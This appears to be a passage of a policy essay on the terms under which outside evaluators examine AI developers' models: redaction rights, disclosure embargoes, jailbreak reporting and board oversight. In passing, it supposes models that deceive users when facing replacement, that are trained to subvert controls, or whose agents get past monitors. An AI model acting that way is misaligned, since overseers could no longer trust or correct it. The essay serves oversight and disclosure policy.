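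The private exchanges also changed what the public saw. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones, after Anthropic dealt with many of the original points by improving its report. This is a good use of private review. If METR hadn't disclosed the earlier totals, though, readers might have thought that Anthropic's original case was stronger than it was.

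METR still reads material that the public cannot. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's February 2026 report, drew on five passages missing from the public version and on answers to more than two dozen questions. But companies have not steadily given up their powers over METR's own text.

| Publication by METR | What the developer could do |
|---|---|
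| Report on GPT-5, 2025 | Withhold approval |
| Review of Anthropic's sabotage report, October 2025 | Review the text before publication |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Decide which of its non-public facts METR could disclose |
| Post on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Withhold approval |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, 20 October 2026 | Veto publication or redact any part |
| Assessment of Anthropic's AI research, 5 November 2026 | Redact any non-public information |
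| Summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.2, 9 November 2026 | Edit the text, with METR signing off on the final version |

The last three rows concern the same evaluator and the same company, within three weeks. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed their review. They said that Anthropic made no redactions and that they did not change any conclusions. They had begun the work before Anthropic announced better terms, and they expected future projects to have different terms. When a company doesn't use its veto, readers can't tell from the review that it had one, so they depend on the evaluator to tell them.

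According to METR (2026), it drafted the summary of Claude Mythos 5.2 in Anthropic's system card, and Anthropic could then review and edit the text. Claude Mythos 5.2 was an early version of a model that METR also covered in its assessment of 5 November. Anthropic could redact facts from that assessment but not rewrite sentences, and METR based it on much more internal information. The assessment is therefore a better guide to METR's view of that model.

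### The promises of September 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, the heads of leading AI companies promised outsiders much more freedom. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters. Days later, OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". Sam Altman pledged employee-level access on 12 September.

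On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter on what such promises should mean. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks. They asked for evaluators to have full editorial control and for evidence to be released along with findings. Under their proposal, companies could request redactions only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. They also asked for narrower confidentiality agreements and for protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, for evaluators who reach unflattering conclusions.

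In October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The sources said the companies feared embedded staff would take proprietary information to rivals. One said the measures under discussion included having the company's employees observe the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

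Those precautions might prevent leaks, but they would make evaluations less informative. An engineer is less likely to mention a problem while a colleague is taking notes. And if evaluators can't work inside two companies at once, they lose one of the main advantages outsiders have, the ability to compare companies' current practices directly.

The negotiations do not prove that either company broke its promise. Amodei spoke of key findings, and a company can leave every finding untouched while removing most of the evidence for it. Anthropic did this to METR's November assessment. "Editorial independence" is also compatible with heavy redaction. The open letter's signatories anticipated this and asked for evidence to be released too, but they accepted an exception for intellectual property, and most of the disagreements arise over that exception.

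### What Anthropic has agreed

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The terms are the most generous that a leading developer has made public. The six evaluators have company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with alignment colleagues. METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices.

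Anthropic gave up the right to veto these reports. The Ukrainian news story *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) quotes the main terms. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow, predefined categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of its model architectures. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

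METR has the right to call a redaction unjustified, which is a real improvement on being able to say only that a redaction exists. If METR wrote that Anthropic had removed evidence of a serious problem without good reason, journalists and regulators would know what to ask about. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out that Anthropic decides whether material falls within a category. METR cannot publish a redacted passage even if it objects to the redaction.

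These terms also seem to allow fewer redactions than those for METR's November assessment, which let Anthropic redact "any non-public information". METR began that assessment before the October announcement, so an older agreement may have applied. METR's next reports from inside the company will show whether it can publish more evidence under the new categories.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank cannot send its examiners away, because they work for the regulator and have legal authority, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

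Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, which could pay for many more evaluators. However, the open letter, published on the same day, calls for embedded evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the developer. A large consultancy that helps customers adopt AI may struggle to meet that condition.

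### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its first embedded evaluators a month after Anthropic. Apollo Research and Transluce have set out their terms in some detail. OpenAI mainly described the subjects of METR's and Goodfire's projects, so the table has gaps for those two.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce | METR | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Four months | Six weeks from early December | Two assessments, the first covering one training run | Continuing collaboration |
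| Access | Selected public and unreleased models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected internal tests and past transcripts | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the chosen run | Models' internals, using Goodfire's own platform |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information | – | – |
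| Employee conversations | With pre-approved staff; attestation or independent proof needed before publication | Not among the announced terms | – | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Internal-only models | Has access to some | Has access to at least one, but may not publish the results | – | – |
| Disclosure of limits | May explain redactions, refused attestations and questions it could not assess | May report refused access and redactions that meaningfully affected its conclusions | – | – |

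OpenAI also has common protocols for these projects, covering, for example, dispute resolution, cooling-off periods and time to address findings before publication.

Apollo has a better redaction clause than Transluce. Transluce's terms let OpenAI ask it to remove non-public information, which covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns. Apollo's terms at least bar OpenAI from asking for a removal because a finding is unfavourable. That motive would be hard to prove, though, because an unfavourable finding usually contains confidential details that OpenAI could give as its reason.

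METR's first assessment will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run yet of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for successful results. METR would set its own priorities within that run, which is valuable because OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed some failures. Goodfire's project is the least like a public assessment, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make the models safer.

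### Does OpenAI have a veto?

A veto would let OpenAI stop a report or remove a conclusion without giving a reason. OpenAI had this power over METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol, which needed its approval. It has no veto over Apollo's two planned reports, because the terms bar redactions made simply to remove bad news. Transluce likewise has editorial control over its report on the released models.

OpenAI can still keep particular facts from being published. It can refuse access to the records that would reveal a problem, decline to confirm what an employee said, or enforce the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. Transluce also can't simply turn down OpenAI's "requests" for redactions. It expects that they could limit the evidence it can share, and its agreement provides an appeals process for disputes about them.

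Suppose Apollo concludes that OpenAI's training rewarded a model for subverting its controls. OpenAI could not remove that conclusion just because it was embarrassing, but it could ask Apollo to take out the training data and transcripts as confidential. Apollo would then publish an alarming conclusion and explain that much of the evidence was missing. This is far better than publishing nothing, but OpenAI could publicly dispute the conclusion, and Apollo could not use the removed evidence to defend it.

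OpenAI's power over anything that Transluce finds in an internal-only model can therefore fairly be called a veto, but its power over Apollo's conclusions cannot.

### Why the ban on internal-only models matters

Companies may withhold their most capable models from release, as Anthropic was doing in August 2026. The prototype behind the Hugging Face attack was also not meant for release, so METR could not have published its central findings if it had investigated under Transluce's terms.

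The ban could also make an accurate report misleading. Transluce will study how well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. If the tests worked well on a released model but missed most of the deception by a newer, internal one, Transluce would be allowed to publish only the good result. Readers would then be more confident in the tests than Transluce was.

Disclosing the limits doesn't solve this problem. Transluce has already announced the ban, so a general reminder would look the same whether the internal model had done well or badly. A more specific warning might count as publishing a result. The board's safety committee will get the unredacted findings, but the public will not.

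OpenAI has legitimate reasons to protect unreleased models, since a detailed report could reveal to competitors what it is working on and how well the work is going. That would justify withholding a model's design or delaying some results, but it is a poor reason to ban publication of every result, particularly if the company uses the model for months and never releases it. In November, Anthropic let METR publish the test scores of unreleased models under labels such as "Model 3 Early", which shows that a company can conceal a product's identity and still let the public learn something about its risks.

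### Critics of the pilot and OpenAI's reply

Many AI safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's programme was far more limited than the employee-like access Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected to the projects' narrow scope and said that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

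This rule could discourage the people with the most to say, because an engineer who thinks managers have ignored a serious problem may not want them to know about the conversation. Anthropic let METR contact employees privately in 2025, so OpenAI's rule is stricter in this respect than Anthropic's was a year earlier.

Von Arx also noted that no evaluator has access to OpenAI's Slack. Internal messages would show what staff were worried about before anyone wrote an official account, and might lead an evaluator to a problem that no test covers. The messages also contain personal remarks, legal advice and plans unrelated to safety, so OpenAI has some reason to restrict access. It could address that concern by giving evaluators access only to the channels about training, monitoring and incidents.

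OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and can use the attestation process for things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

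The lack of agreed standards, which Anthropic has also noted, is a fair reason to begin with a pilot. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI's terms are so much narrower than those Anthropic announced a month earlier. Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It intends to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment with deeper access, though it and OpenAI have not settled the details. If the terms of that assessment are no broader, the argument that the pilot was only a first step will be much less convincing.

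### Proposed standards

METR used the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard for the Frontier Risk Report, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. If evaluators describe their contracts in the same way, readers can compare them and companies will find it harder to present an unusual restriction as normal. But documenting a restriction doesn't remove it, so Transluce can follow AEF-1 and still be unable to publish a result about an internal-only model. The signatories of the open letter cite AEF-1 as one example of the terms they want, and say embedded evaluations need far more work.

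Apollo Research's principles, published on 30 September 2026, centre on testing a developer's specific safety claims and reporting the results publicly. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI follows this design, which makes omitted results easier to notice, because a report on four claims that gives a verdict on only three has an obvious gap. But a developer that helps to choose the claims can leave out an awkward one. Apollo also warned that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions, and a right to publish cannot guarantee that influence.

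METR set out its own approach to risk assessments on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. Under its transparency rule, as METR applied it in November, the developer may redact non-public information, but METR can disclose whether the developer did so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. This is less than the open letter's signatories wanted, because the rule doesn't limit the kinds of non-public information a company can withhold. Anthropic's new agreement is stronger on that point.

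Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce provides for one report after six weeks of work, and Apollo's provides for two reports from a four-month project. The reports under either agreement might not cover a problem that appears in the next training run.

The people who negotiate these contracts know that the terms fall short. Transluce's chief executive, chief scientist and head of governance all signed the open letter in a personal capacity. The letter lists public release of findings and evidence among the minimum conditions for a credible embedded evaluation. Two months later, Transluce accepted an agreement that prevents it from publishing anything it finds in OpenAI's internal-only models. If it had refused, it would not have seen those models.

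## Which findings should stay confidential, and for how long?

Publishing some of what these contracts keep private would do harm. In the earlier example of a filter that lets through help with chemical weapons, a report explaining how to get past the filter would endanger people. The public could still safely learn that the filter fails, how badly, and whether the developer has fixed it. A single confidentiality clause may cover all of this, although the reasons for withholding each part differ.

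Developers and evaluators have four main reasons for secrecy. Each justifies withholding different things, for a different length of time.

| Reason | What to withhold | What they can still publish | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Training methods, model designs, product plans | The finding, its severity, and what kind of evidence is missing | Until the details would no longer help a competitor much |
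| Help for attackers | The working method and any dangerous answers | Which safeguard failed, how serious the failure is, and whether it still exists | As long as the method works on a model people can use |
| Flaws not yet fixed | Enough detail to find the flaw | The developer, the product, the date of the report and the deadline | Until the deadline |
| Personal and third-party data | Names, private messages, customers' files, other companies' secrets | Totals, paraphrases, and the finding without identifying details | Usually for good |

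### Why evidence of risk overlaps with trade secrets

Trade secrets are the hardest findings to handle, because the facts that show whether a model is dangerous are often about how the company built it. Apollo Research, for example, needs OpenAI's training records to check its first claim, but competitors would want those records too. Transcripts of a model's raw reasoning may be the best proof that it planned to deceive someone, but another company could use them to train its own model. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence about its faster research for a similar reason.

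A developer has a weaker commercial case for hiding how its monitors work than for hiding how it trains powerful models. If a competitor copies a better training method, the original developer loses money and the public may face dangerous models sooner. Copying a better way to catch misbehaving agents also takes away the developer's advantage, but it makes the public safer. The developer may still have to hide some details of its monitors from attackers.

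Trade secrets also lose their value. New models arrive so often that a competitor would probably learn little from details of a two-year-old model. A contract could give each commercial redaction an expiry date, after which the evaluator could restore the passage unless the developer gave a new reason to withhold it.

Evaluators also protect these secrets internally. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers involved in testing an unreleased model know which developer it comes from, and they refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda". METR also warns staff against confirming that they lack access to something, because this lets a listener work out what they do have. These precautions against leaks are sensible, but they also make it hard for staff to mention that a developer has refused them access, so METR has to record any refusal in its official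 reports for the public to learn of it.

### Attackers and private data

A method that defeats a safeguard may stay dangerous for a long time. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (August 2026) lets the organisation withhold details that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as instructions for making biological or chemical weapons. It mentions models that anyone can download as a particular concern, because the developer cannot fix the copies people already have. A method that works on such a model may have to stay secret for years, but users still need to know that the safeguard doesn't work.

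Transluce may also hold back some of the prompts that exposed a flaw to check later whether the developer has fixed it. If it handed over every prompt, the developer could train the model to refuse those prompts and leave the broader weakness in place.

Announcing that a flaw exists may help attackers a little by showing them where to look. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown flaws in widely used software, accepts this risk. Its public log, *Reporting Transparency*, lists a flaw in part of Apple's macOS that the team reported on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027, but doesn't describe the flaw. An AI evaluator could publish a similar entry, such as "serious weakness in a safeguard against biological misuse, reported 1 November, not yet fixed, report due 31 December". The entry wouldn't reveal how to defeat the safeguard, and readers would notice if the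 report failed to appear.

Evaluators can usually publish a finding without exposing personal or third-party data. An evaluator that reads logs may see customers' conversations, employees' names and files that an agent took from other companies. It can remove these and still report that the agent took files from three companies. If the details matter, it can ask the people affected for permission to publish them. A finding that depends on one employee's account is harder to publish, because even a paraphrase may reveal to managers who spoke. The evaluator may have to find the same fact in a document first.

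### How software companies handle unfixed flaws

If security researchers publish a software flaw as soon as they find it, attackers can use it before the software's maker (the vendor) has a fix, but if they tell only the vendor, it may do nothing. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher reports the flaw privately, gives the vendor a fixed period to repair it, and then publishes it whether or not the repair is ready. The period of silence is called an embargo.

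The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has taken reports of software flaws and passed them to vendors since 1988. CERT/CC (2000) announced that from 9 October of that year it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. According to Government Technology, CERT/CC would still not publish exploits, which are code that shows how to use a flaw in an attack.

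CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day period before publication, but staff can publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the repair requires a change to an industry standard. They warn vendors before publishing and include a vendor's statement even when it contradicts their own assessment. An AI evaluator could easily publish a developer's statement in the same way, which would let the developer respond publicly without controlling the report.

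Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publication. The team plans to cut this to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. If attackers are already using a flaw against users, the team publishes after 7 days. It can delay publication to prevent harm on a very large scale, but it records these exceptions publicly and has granted only five in 12 years.

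Until November 2026, Project Zero kept a flaw's details private for a further 30 days so that users could install the repair. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explained that the team dropped this delay because attackers can now use AI to compare software before and after a repair, work out the flaw and exploit it almost immediately. Keeping the details private for another month therefore gives users a false sense of safety. AI also makes it more likely that several people will find the same flaw, so it is less likely to stay secret.

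OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of private work to repair critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used to run websites. The security firm Calif had found one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol, and another security firm, Wiz, discovered the flaws independently. Keeping the flaws private gave companies such as Cloudflare time to prepare protections before the announcement. But if two security firms could find the same flaw, an attacker might have found it too.

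### Do deadlines speed up repairs?

CERT/CC defends its deadline mainly from experience. Its staff say that researchers who have no responsible way to get a flaw published often feel they have to publish it themselves to force the vendor to act. That is a good reason to have some deadline, but it doesn't show how much faster a deadline makes vendors work.

The best-known statistical study, by Ashish Arora and three colleagues in 2010, used records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus. They found that a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment once the flaw was public. Project Zero reported that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it sent them in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018.

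Neither result isolates the effect of a deadline. Arora and colleagues measured what happened after publication, but a deadline is supposed to work before publication, through the threat of it. Project Zero had no comparison group of vendors without a deadline, so vendors may have become faster for other reasons. Still, vendors clearly respond to publicity, so a credible threat of it probably has some effect.

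There is even less evidence on how long findings should stay confidential. CERT/CC thinks 45 days is tough for a large organisation and that a shorter period wouldn't realistically help. Project Zero is moving to 30 days because it thinks AI has made slow repairs too dangerous. If vendors can't work that fast, it will disclose more flaws before they are fixed.

### A worked example

Suppose a flaw causes 1 unit of expected harm a day while it is secret, because an attacker may find it independently, and 5 units a day once it is public but not fixed. The harm stops when the developer fixes the flaw.

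With no deadline, the developer takes 180 days to fix the flaw, so at 1 unit of harm a day the total is 180. With a 90-day deadline, it hurries and finishes on day 80, for a total of 80. If it misses the deadline and finishes on day 100, the flaw does 90 units of harm while secret and 50 in the ten days after publication, for a total of 140. Immediate publication pressures the developer into finishing in 30 days, but at 5 units a day the total is 150.

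| | Day of fix | Secret 1, public 5 | Secret 1, public 2 | Secret 2, public 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 180 | 180 | 180 | 360 |
| 90-day deadline, met | 80 | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| 90-day deadline, missed | 100 | 140 | 110 | 230 |
| Immediate publication | 30 | 150 | 60 | 150 |

With the original figures, the deadline is better than either alternative even when the developer misses it. But if public exposure causes only 2 units of harm a day, immediate publication is best, with a total of 60. The harm might be this low if few people had the skill to use the flaw, or if users could protect themselves by switching the product off.

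The last column shows why Silvanovich's argument matters. If AI doubles the daily harm from a secret flaw, because attackers are more likely to find it themselves, immediate publication causes less total harm than the 90-day deadline. A 30-day deadline would be better still, with a total of 60, if it made the developer fix the flaw privately in that time, which the developer has shown it can do.

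The example leaves out the time users take to install a fix. That delay matters a lot for ordinary software but less for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, where one update protects everyone. An embargo can therefore end soon after the developer fixes such a model. If people have downloaded the model, the harm may continue indefinitely.

### Adapting embargoes to AI

People who find a way round an AI model's safeguards often have nobody to report it to. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a definite route for reporting jailbreaks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a jailbreak that worked for many kinds of harmful request, and included evidence that it produced guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only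 an automated reply.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay people to find failures in their safeguards against biological and chemical misuse, but participants must sign confidentiality agreements with no end date. Anthropic's agreement bars them from disclosing even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it consents. It is also unclear whether participants may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. Coordinated disclosure also starts with a private report, but it includes a deadline and publication. Anthropic's programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks is more open. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic.

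Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose changes in two stages. Developers could immediately narrow their confidentiality agreements to cover only harmful outputs and full prompts. Researchers could then describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the flaw or a set period had passed. Developers would also publish how they grade severity, accept reports all year and share fixes with one another. Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive the reports, grade them by a common standard and notify every affected developer at once under a limited embargo. It would then help researchers publish their findings, and would release figures on how long each model took to fix.

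Both authors have a stake in their plan because they work with people who look for jailbreaks, and those people would get more credit and money under it. But a common grading standard would also help developers, which now have no such standard for sorting urgent reports from trivial ones.

In 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues made a broader proposal in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They suggested standard forms for reporting flaws, so that developers could reproduce and rank them more easily, and legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules. They also proposed shared infrastructure for sending a report to everyone it affects, because a flaw in one model may also appear in other companies' models and in products built on them. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities put part of this in place with FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws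 into CERT/CC's process, though its success depends on whether developers respond.

Constantin reported that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors allow time for repairs before publication. This is reasonable if the time has a limit. Without one, the developer has little reason to hurry, as in the 180-day example.

Transluce's policy sets a 60-day limit on confidentiality for security flaws in publicly available systems, which it will extend only by mutual agreement and if the developer is making a good-faith effort. However, any binding agreement that Transluce signs in return for special access takes precedence over the policy. When Transluce announced the OpenAI pilot, it didn't say how many days before release OpenAI will receive the report. Evaluators could avoid this uncertainty by stating the maximum delay when they announce a project.

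AI developers and evaluators may also disagree about whether a flaw is fixed. A software patch usually closes a particular hole, whereas retraining a filter may only reduce its failure rate from 60% to 5%. Project Zero used to negotiate with vendors over whether they had fixed a flaw, but stopped when AI began finding several a week in products where the team had once found a few a year. It now publishes on a fixed date, even if the vendor fixed the flaw weeks earlier. The same rule would suit AI evaluators, who could report the remaining failure rate on that date.

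### What if nobody knows how to fix it?

An embargo makes sense only if someone can use the time to repair the flaw. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model tends to deceive its users when it expects to be replaced, and nobody knows how to train this out of it. After a 90-day embargo, the model will still behave the same way, and the public will have trusted it all that time without knowing about the problem.

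Whether to publish a finding depends mainly on who could use it. An attacker gains little from learning that a model sometimes lies, but a company about to let the model manage its accounts could choose a different one, and other researchers could look for a remedy. A flaw like this may do less harm each day once it is public, so there is no reason to delay publication.

If a jailbreak has no known fix, the evaluator should keep the method secret, because publishing it would help attackers for as long as people use the model. But telling people that the safeguard is unreliable would let customers add their own protections and put pressure on the developer to restrict access to the model.

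Transluce similarly distinguishes security flaws from behavioural ones, such as deception and manipulation. It gives developers advance notice of security flaws, which its policy defines partly by whether a technical fix is feasible. For behavioural flaws, it decides case by case, based on whether the developer is likely to fix the problem in the time allowed and whether secrecy would help or harm the public.

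Developers can gain by calling a problem fixable or unfixable, whichever delays disclosure longer. Google has defended its lack of a disclosure programme for jailbreaks by saying that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. An evaluator can partly test such claims by asking the developer for a repair plan with dates. If the developer has no plan, there is no repair to justify keeping the finding confidential.

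### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

Most evidence about loss of control (AI systems escaping human control) concerns behaviour that nobody can reliably prevent. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of this evidence as possible because there are no settled methods for judging it. She wrote the essay in a personal capacity, not for METR.

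She argues that a financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with established rules, but there are no equivalent rules for deciding whether a powerful model might try to undermine its developer. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but their training may have only taught the models to do well on those tests. The companies' public safety claims are also too general to prove or disprove, so if an auditor approved one, readers would mostly learn the auditor's opinion.

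Cotra wants outside investigators to spend less effort on verifying claims and more on finding new evidence, which other scientists can then interpret. She expects three benefits. Competing developers could learn which safety methods work, something they find legally and socially difficult to do in private. Standards could be set with help from scientists outside the companies, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain less from rapid progress. Readers could also judge the evaluators, making it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

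The last benefit is especially valuable because evaluators depend so heavily on developers for access. An evaluator can hide leniency toward a company more easily in a general verdict than in a report that shows its data and reasoning. METR and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of Anthropic's acceleration was due to AI. An outside economist or statistician with access to the redacted evidence could have helped settle that question.

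Apollo Research is testing four specific safety claims at OpenAI, an approach that Cotra has doubts about. The two approaches can be combined, since a precise claim gives investigators something to look for. But if Apollo reports that a claim is true and OpenAI redacts the supporting evidence, other scientists won't be able to tell whether Apollo used a good test.

Cotra accepts that trade secrets and limited staff time will prevent complete openness. METR explained its methods in the Hugging Face report but did not release its code or the instructions it gave to its AI tools. Her argument for openness is also weaker when the evidence would help someone cause harm. A detailed account of how agents got past a monitor might teach other people how to do it, or end up in the training data of later models. Evaluators should withhold those details while the developer repairs the monitor, as they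 would for any other unfixed flaw. Where people already agree on how to test a safeguard, as with a simple filter, readers can rely more on a competent evaluator's verdict and need less of the evidence.

### Would disclosure rules discourage developers from looking?

In 2025, METR argued that developers should share more about their models, including unreleased ones, but it also raised an objection to requiring disclosure. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* summarises the concern that developers may avoid discovering risks if they have to disclose them. For example, a company that never tests whether its model can deceive people would have no test results on deception to report.

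Fear of lawsuits already gives developers a reason not to record dangers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest it may also explain why some developers ignore reports of jailbreaks.

In the earlier example of 1,000 models, the developer detects 180 serious problems and publishes 90. Suppose a new rule makes it publish everything it detects, and it responds by testing less, so that it detects only 120. The public now learns of 30 more problems. But the developer misses 60 problems that it would previously have found, and it can't fix those, so the rule may have made its models more dangerous.

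If the developer had published the extra findings without cutting its tests, the rule would have been a clear success. Nobody has measured whether developers are more likely to do this or to cut tests. They need many of these tests anyway, since a model that deceives its users or breaks out of its test environment is also a bad product. They would probably be more tempted to cut tests for rare dangers that customers don't notice, which are often the most serious.

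METR suggested sharing information at different levels of confidentiality, so that a developer would not have to publish every finding. The developer would then have less to lose from discovering a danger, but other scientists would not get the evidence that Cotra wants them to have. A developer could instead publish a list of the dangers it tested for, when it ran each test, and how much effort it spent, even if some results stayed private for a time. It would then look bad if it skipped a test as well as if it failed one.

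Outside evaluators with access can limit the damage further, because they can test for problems that the developer is reluctant to look for. They can also notice when a company quietly drops a test it ran on its previous model.

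## Who should see what the public is not shown?

A finding can be shared outside the company without being made public. The developer's board, a government body, other developers or a panel of experts could receive details that would help attackers or competitors if published. A recipient is useful if it can understand the finding, can make the developer act, and has little reason to hide the finding.

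### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's unredacted findings. The Foundation says this committee oversees safety and security practices across all of OpenAI. The Foundation is a nonprofit that controls the for-profit company that builds OpenAI's models. The attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions before they let OpenAI adopt this structure in October 2025, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the agreement with California.

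At least two committee members could follow a technical argument about whether a model deceives its testers. The chair, Zico Kolter, is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026, helped invent a standard method of training language models from human feedback and has evaluated advanced models for the US government.

They may not have the time, however. Tyler Whitmer, a critic of OpenAI's restructuring, said on an 80,000 Hours podcast that the committee had four part-time volunteer members and no permanent staff. The podcast was recorded before Christiano joined. Even the full-time investigators of the Hugging Face attack needed AI agents to get through the transcripts. Part-time directors can read a report from Transluce, but they will struggle to check the records themselves if OpenAI's staff dispute it. The agreement with California requires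 the Foundation to give the committee proper staff and resources, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign page highly critical of the company.

The committee has much more power than its staffing would suggest. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition that opposed the original plan, says that the Foundation has approval rights over safety and security decisions and can halt a model's release. TechCrunch reported in September 2026 that the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases new models. No outside evaluator has a comparable power.

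Halting a release does nothing about a model that OpenAI never meant to release, such as the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack. The Foundation's approval rights cover safety decisions in general, so the committee could probably also restrict internal use, and would need to if Transluce found a grave problem in such a model.

### How independent is the committee?

OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests when they make safety and security decisions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026). This duty is unusually strict, but outsiders can't easily tell whether directors obey it. A director might discuss a planned share sale in one meeting, then have to disregard the share price when making a safety decision in the next.

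Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that within a year at least two of them, including the committee's chair, must not. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, exactly two of the eleven, Kolter and Christiano, are not on the company's board, though Christiano attends it as a non-voting observer. If the committee kept its other three members when Christiano joined, directors of the company hold three of its five seats.

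The committee may also have to judge its own decisions. It had the final say on releasing OpenAI's Astra model in early September 2026, so an alarming finding about Astra would reflect badly on the people who approved it.

Christiano also has ties to evaluators. He is married to one of the Hugging Face investigators, and he founded the Alignment Research Center, which METR used to be part of. He seems unlikely to suppress an evaluator's warning, but OpenAI's staff could fairly ask whether he would be sceptical enough of a weak one.

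A committee also needs employees to tell it what the official reports leave out. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote to the committee and two other OpenAI bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and work with outside experts. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. The three denied leaking to the press and said they had followed the company's norms at the time. This is only their account, and their fear that OpenAI would stop working with METR did not come true. But if they are right that staff are afraid, the committee will hear less from the people who see problems first.

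OpenAI has not announced any duty for the committee to tell the public or a regulator what it learns from Transluce. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents when Christiano joined. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, the committee's private deliberations shouldn't reassure anyone much. The committee could publish the number of serious findings it receives, the date of each and whether it ordered a change, without revealing technical details.

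Directors may also simply leave their powers unused, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust did with its power to request an outside review.

### Government testing bodies

Governments employ specialists in biological weapons, chemical weapons and hacking, can handle classified information, and don't depend on the developer's profits. These are good reasons to send a government body the details of a dangerous ability. Whether the public learns anything then depends on the government.

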